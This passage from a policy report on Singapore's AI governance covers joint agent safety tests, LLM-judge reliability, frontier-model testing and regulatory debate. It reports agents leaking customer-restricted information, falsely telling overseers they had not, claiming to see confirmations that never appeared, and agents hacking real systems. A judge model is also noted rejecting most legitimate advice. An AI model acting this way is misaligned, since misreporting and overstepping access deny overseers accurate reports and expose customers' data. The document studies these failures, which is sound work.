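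The study scored correctness and safety separately, which avoids the main problem with the earlier pass rates. If an agent never sent an email, the graders marked the question of whether the email leaked anything "not applicable" instead of safe.

In one task, a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent can see but must not share. A judge model checked the record of each run, including the agent's messages and tool use, against a list of yes-or-no criteria. In Singapore's runs, two of the three agents handled the order correctly every time but also broke at least one safety rule in each run. The third broke no safety rules and was only slightly less accurate. A company that measured only whether its agent resolved the query would have preferred the two agents that leaked information.

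Across all the tasks, the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 16.7% to 58.3% in Singapore's tests and from 15% to 35% in Korea's. The agents met at least 74% of the correctness criteria and 80% of the safety criteria in every set of tests. Most failed runs therefore contained only a few mistakes, though one mistake can expose a customer's data.

Agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. One recognised that it must not tell a customer about an internal risk flag, told the customer anyway, and then reported that it had not. Another claimed to have seen a flight booking confirmation that never appeared on its screen, and added the flights to a calendar. Companies need to check the record of an agent's actions because its own summary may be wrong.

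The two institutes' results differed even though they used the same models and scenarios. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the safest agent had a perfect run 58.3% of the time in Singapore's version of the test and 35% in Korea's. One laboratory's score may therefore reflect how it built the test as well as how the agent behaves.

### AI models as judges

All of these studies used AI judges, because people cannot read thousands of long records. In the chatbot exercise, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. In the tests of agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language, and the judges were usually more lenient than people.

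Canada's National Research Council tested LLM judges in a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with a co-author from IMDA. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge a chatbot's answers to about 350 prompts. Some prompts asked for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, while others concerned overt harms such as violence. The researchers translated the English prompts and answers into five other languages and asked the judges whether each answer met criteria such as safety and helpfulness.

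Simple agreement rates can mislead, because two judges who each label 90% of answers safe at random will still agree 82% of the time. The researchers therefore also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

On the safety of the English advice, the judges agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. On overt harms they agreed 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. The judges disagreed partly because they applied different definitions of "safe". One rejected most of the advice on the grounds that a chatbot should not advise on regulated matters at all. Individual judges were also inconsistent. One accepted an English answer that lacked a warning but rejected the Hindi translation for lacking one. The study had no human answers for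 comparison, so it could measure the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

Baek and colleagues had much better results with narrower questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it contained anything sensitive. When people checked a sample of the runs, they agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's tests and 95.6% in Korea's. The tasks and models differed from those in the other studies, so the narrower questions may not account for the whole improvement. Writing such specific questions also takes people who know the task, as the pilot's participants had found.

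### Frontier models and the Microsoft agreement

Most of this work tests whether an AI system behaves reliably in ordinary use. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a frontier model, one of the most capable available, could do if misused, such as carry out a serious cyberattack or help make a biological weapon. A hospital's reporting tool could pass every accuracy test even if its underlying model had dangerous hacking capabilities. These evaluations are most useful before release, when the developer can still add safeguards or decide not to release the model.

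Singapore has done much less of this second kind of testing. In November 2024, it helped the US and UK institutes lead a trial of joint testing on one foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build applications). The Singapore AI Safety Institute calls the trial a "proof-of-concept". The 2025 agent exercise included a test of hacking skills, but the UK led that part, and the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the models. In the study with Korea, the institutes reached the agents through APIs, the connections that developers offer to customers. Testers can observe a model's behaviour through an API, but not its internal workings.

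IMDA's agreement with Microsoft could widen its access to frontier models. The two signed a memorandum of understanding on 12 June 2026, amid concern about the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). They said in a joint statement that they would collaborate on research, share information and develop a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models (Malay Mail, 2026). The research covers agents and new evaluation methods, tools and benchmarks, according to TechNode Global.

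The memorandum was an agreement to develop terms of access, and did not itself give IMDA access to a frontier model. How much it adds to Singapore's testing will depend on those terms, especially whether IMDA can examine models before release and publish unfavourable results. Microsoft has a commercial interest in what the terms allow.

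## Why does Wong favour guidance and targeted laws over a general AI law?

Wong thinks regulators and companies should first agree on what good AI practice looks like, while Parliament legislates only against specific harms that are serious or pressing. In July 2025, Foo (2025), in *PDPC’s Denise Wong on Building Trust in Singapore’s Data and AI Future*, asked her whether Singapore might adopt more prescriptive rules for high-risk AI, as the EU has. Wong replied that frameworks and testing were the first steps towards "a consensus on what good looks like". She said the Government would also use "proportionate and targeted legislation", and she did not rule out stricter rules later.

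Wong's stated aim is "just the right amount of guardrails for maximal innovation", so that companies have the confidence to try new products and the public has the confidence to use them. She told Foo that nobody has all the answers about frontier technology, so her staff revise drafts with companies before publication and expect to keep revising most documents afterwards. Singapore is also a small, open market, which makes agreement with other countries important. According to DPEX Network, she added in 2026 that firms differ in their resources, so guidance should leave each of them room to do what it can.

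Other parts of the Government make a related argument about timing. The Civil Service College's *Governing AI* argues that nobody can anticipate every risk and that laws passed too early may not work well. In February 2026, an MP asked whether IMDA would mandate content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools. MDDI (2026), the ministry that oversees IMDA, replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing.

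The Singapore AISI's experiments partly support this reply. In its study with South Korea, the same agents scored differently in the two institutes' versions of the test, so whether an agent met a legal pass mark could have depended on which institute built the test. But a law could give companies many duties that don't require a precise measure of safety, such as reporting serious incidents or telling people that they are talking to a machine.

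Wong often compares safeguards to seatbelts. She told DPEX Network that if a company designs its systems with the passenger in mind, everything else can move quickly, and the company will also cope better when regulations change. The analogy is a good argument for building in protection early, but a weaker one for leaving protection voluntary, because Singapore law requires people to wear seatbelts.

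Wong has also changed how she describes the relationship between innovation and protection. In 2024 she spoke of balancing economic opportunity with public safety, and an interview with her that July was titled *Balancing Act* (2024). *Singapore's AI ambitions are reshaping role of its privacy regulator* (Galvez, 2026) reports that she told the regulatory news service MLex two years later that she did not see privacy and AI innovation as needing a balance. "They come hand in hand," she said. That is true when good protection makes customers willing to share their data, but the two can still conflict. Under the PDPC's 2026 proposal, for example, companies would tell customers how to opt out of AI training, and each customer who opts out leaves the company with less data.

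### The election deepfake law

Wong's example of targeted legislation is a law against deepfakes during elections. Parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act in October 2024, before the May 2025 general election. The Act bans online election advertising that uses digitally generated or altered content to realistically show a candidate saying or doing something that never happened. The ban applies from when the President issues the writ for an election until polling closes. The Returning Officer, who runs the election, can order people and platforms to take the content down. A social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

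The ban covers fakes made with AI or with ordinary editing software. Parliament could therefore describe the harm without having to define AI or sort AI systems by risk. MDDI (2026) cites the Act as an example of what the Government does when existing measures are inadequate and it can design a suitable response.

A law this narrow does not help a politician whose likeness is faked a month before the election writ is issued, or a private person whose face appears in a fraudulent investment advertisement. Those victims must rely on other laws, such as the Online Criminal Harms Act, which MDDI says lets the police disrupt scams that use AI.

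Wong said that "we moved" the Act, apparently meaning the Government. Her official biographies credit her with the earlier amendments on social media harms, but not with this law.

### The Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Sandbox

The PDPC's Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Sandbox, which opened in 2022, is an example of guidance in Wong's approach. A company brings a proposed system to the PDPC before launching it, and officials consider whether the design would comply with Singapore's privacy law. According to Galvez, they examine the system's architecture and engineering safeguards. These can include secure multiparty computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data.

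The advice can be specific. Wong gave the example, "Maybe you need to add a salt to your hash." A hash function turns data, such as a phone number, into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. A bank and a retailer that want to find out which customers they share could hash their customers' phone numbers and compare the results. But Singapore phone numbers have only eight digits, so anyone who obtained the hashes could hash every possible number and look for matches. A salt is random data that the companies add to each number before hashing it. If they keep the salt secret, an outsider cannot run this attack.

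The companies learn about the weakness before any customer's data is at risk, and they learn more about how the regulator will interpret the law. The PDPC learns how engineers actually use the technology. Wong told Foo that several years of running the sandbox had helped her staff work out how companies could adopt these tools affordably, and that the PDPC had then written an adoption guide for senior managers.

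The sandbox works within a binding law, the Personal Data Protection Act, which gives companies a reason to ask whether their designs comply. A company that wants advice on the voluntary Agentic AI Framework has less at stake.

### Does voluntary guidance reach the firms that most need it?

Careless companies can disregard a voluntary framework, and the companies that follow it may be those that already want to avoid accidents. MPs from the opposition and the governing party have asked when the Government would go further. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim of the opposition Workers' Party asked what would trigger a move from the voluntary Agentic AI Framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied, without naming a trigger, that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would adjust the framework as necessary.

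In July Alex Yeo, of the governing People's Action Party, asked what risk thresholds would justify regulation. The ministry answered with general considerations, such as the nature of the harm, which it later cited again for chatbot disclosures. When his party colleague Cai Yinzhou asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer. These considerations are sensible, but a company or a victim cannot tell from them how much harm would justify regulation.

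The Government's best reply is that careless firms are still subject to other laws, including those on personal data and online crime. Customers can also press firms to be careful. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* suggests that voluntary frameworks could become requirements in practice through procurement, insurance and the checks that businesses make on their suppliers. A bank might refuse to buy an AI agent from a vendor that cannot show how it limits the agent's access to data. This pressure works best on firms that sell to large organisations, and much less well on a small company that offers a risky chatbot directly to the public, since few of its users will ask for test results.

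Waiting also lets a small country copy rules that have worked elsewhere. Dirk Hartung, a law professor at Singapore Management University, made this point about the EU's online safety rules for ChatGPT and other services. In *EU landmark rules for ChatGPT give Singapore the blueprint* (Chee, 2026), he said that once companies have built protections for Europe, they "will have a hard time arguing" that they cannot offer them in Singapore. In the same article, the lawyer Ben Chester Cheong argued that Singapore can move quickly once it has established a risk, citing an April 2026 requirement that app stores stop under-18s from downloading apps not meant for their age. Both were discussing online safety, where Singapore already has binding law to build on. However, people can suffer harm while the Government waits for evidence.

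### How many companies follow the guidance?

There is little evidence of adoption. When Foo asked how industry had taken up the 2024 framework and what gaps had appeared, Wong reported "great feedback" on the more detailed guidance but gave no figures. She said the AI Verify Foundation had over 200 member companies, but membership does not show that a company follows the foundation's guidance, and the 17 organisations in the Global AI Assurance Pilot tested only particular applications.

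IMDA also publishes an annual report with data on AI adoption, according to MDDI (2026), but a company can use AI without following any framework. There appears to be no public count of companies that follow either framework. The figures for data protection are much better. The Act requires organisations to appoint a data protection officer, and more than 190,000 have registered theirs with the PDPC, according to DPEX Network.

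A simple count would miss some of the frameworks' influence. A company might plausibly copy a clause on human approval into its contracts without mentioning IMDA, and outsiders couldn't check. The chatbot info cards are public, so by July 2027 anyone will be able to see whether the companies that planned to introduce them have done so.

### Closeness to industry

The next two objections are inferred from how Singapore has set up these bodies, not taken from a named critic. The first is that large technology companies help steer the AI Verify Foundation through its governing committee and might prefer tests that their products pass easily. Wong told Foo that the Foundation also includes small companies and "demand-side companies", which use AI or build applications with it. Big technology firms are therefore not the only members, but general members have no automatic vote on the committee.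 A better reply is that IMDA owns the Foundation, and that its main toolkits are open source, so independent researchers can inspect them and point out missing tests.

IMDA also needs the companies' knowledge. When it signed its agreement with Microsoft, a premier member of the Foundation, the two said that AI was moving faster than any single organisation could manage, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). The need for this knowledge gives Microsoft bargaining power over the terms on which IMDA tests Microsoft's models.

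The other inferred objection is that IMDA promotes the industry it regulates. Wong's job has the same double purpose, so she may have reason to avoid rules that would slow adoption. Her "hand in hand" argument is the natural reply. A serious scandal would damage public trust and slow adoption, so a promoter of AI should also want it to be safe. Singapore combines these roles in finance too, where the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) supervises banks and develops the financial sector. The reply works less well for harms that are hard to see. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects older applicants and none of them finds out, adoption can continue as before.

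### Could other regulators copy it?

Galvez doubts that other countries could easily adopt Singapore's model. It requires constant contact with industry, as well as technical expertise that many privacy regulators may struggle to develop. Other governments may find AI laws or stronger enforcement powers more practical.

A regulator would still need experts under a general AI law, because it would struggle to prove that a system broke the law without understanding the system. Even in Singapore, staff numbers limit how many designs officials can review one by one. The PDPC reaches more companies through published material, including its adoption guide and a free tool for anonymising data. Other regulators could use these without running a sandbox, but they would miss the detailed conversations with engineers that a sandbox allows.

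### A hiring tool in Singapore and the EU

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment tools, such as software that reads job applications and rejects the weakest candidates, as high-risk (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). Among other duties, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the employer must assign people to do so (Wang, 2026, *Final Authority in AI Governance*). A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

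The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, applicants in the EU can rely on its data protection law, which already restricts significant decisions made entirely by machines.

In July, Yeo asked whether Singapore would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions, including employment decisions. MDDI did not commit to this and pointed instead to the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, which will require employers to hire fairly and on merit whether or not they use AI. If software rejected an applicant because of her age, she could therefore have a complaint, but probably not if her only objection was that no person read her application.

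The EU duty is more useful to someone who suspects unfairness but can't prove it, because it requires that someone be able to catch the mistake. But it costs employers money even when the software works well, and a reviewer who approves every rejection adds little protection. Singapore's approach avoids that cost but relies more on applicants noticing that something went wrong.

Wang, who works for a company and promotes his own governance model, finds that the EU places more responsibility on providers, while Singapore's Agentic AI Framework places it mainly on the organisations that deploy agents. A Singapore employer that wants a way to override the software must negotiate for it in the contract, whereas in the EU the vendor will have to build effective oversight into the product.

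### How policy moved in late 2026

Ministers began to speak more openly about stronger safeguards in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. Their statements came after Wong's 2026 interviews and are not evidence of her views.

On 17 September Josephine Teo, the digital minister, compared AI with civil aviation, where she said "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations" keep passengers safe (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026). "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote. The comparison implies binding rules, since airlines cannot opt out of safety regulation. But Teo gave no date and said the safeguards still needed research and testing. For now, she listed existing work such as AI Verify and the model frameworks (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain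 trust*, 2026).

Later that month Singapore joined the EU and 19 other countries in calling for stronger safeguards on frontier models. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan also told the United Nations that countries needed common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Singapore's own AI frameworks remained voluntary, but that is compatible with calling for international rules, because the most capable models come from foreign companies that a small country can't easily regulate alone.

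Teo went further on 2 October, according to *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026). She said that frontier companies' safeguards against misuse were important but insufficient, partly because malicious users can use models that anyone can download. She also said that actions with a bigger potential impact should have stronger safeguards and more human oversight.

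Parliament took up the subject days later, after an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian health database. On 6 October Teo said the Government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). She also said no Singapore agency had reported a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent. The next day her deputy, Tan Kiat How, told MPs that existing rules and guidelines covered agents, but the Government was reviewing how to strengthen them as agents became more autonomous. His reply left open whether the review would lead to new law (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

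On 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, to help countries and companies learn from one another's failures, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). A pilot could help determine which incidents are serious enough to report, a question the Generative AI Framework left open.

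The debate turned to the identity of agents on 4 November, when MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry where businesses could check who is behind an agent and what it is authorised to do. Jasmin Lau, another of Teo's deputies, supported the aim but did not commit to a national registry. She preferred to build on emerging industry standards and then assess whether the country needed one, AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported. MAS was developing a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before it completes a financial transaction. IMDA was exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the domain name system, which matches web addresses to computers, could also identify agents.

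No bill for a general AI law, or for binding rules on AI agents, appears to have followed by early December 2026.
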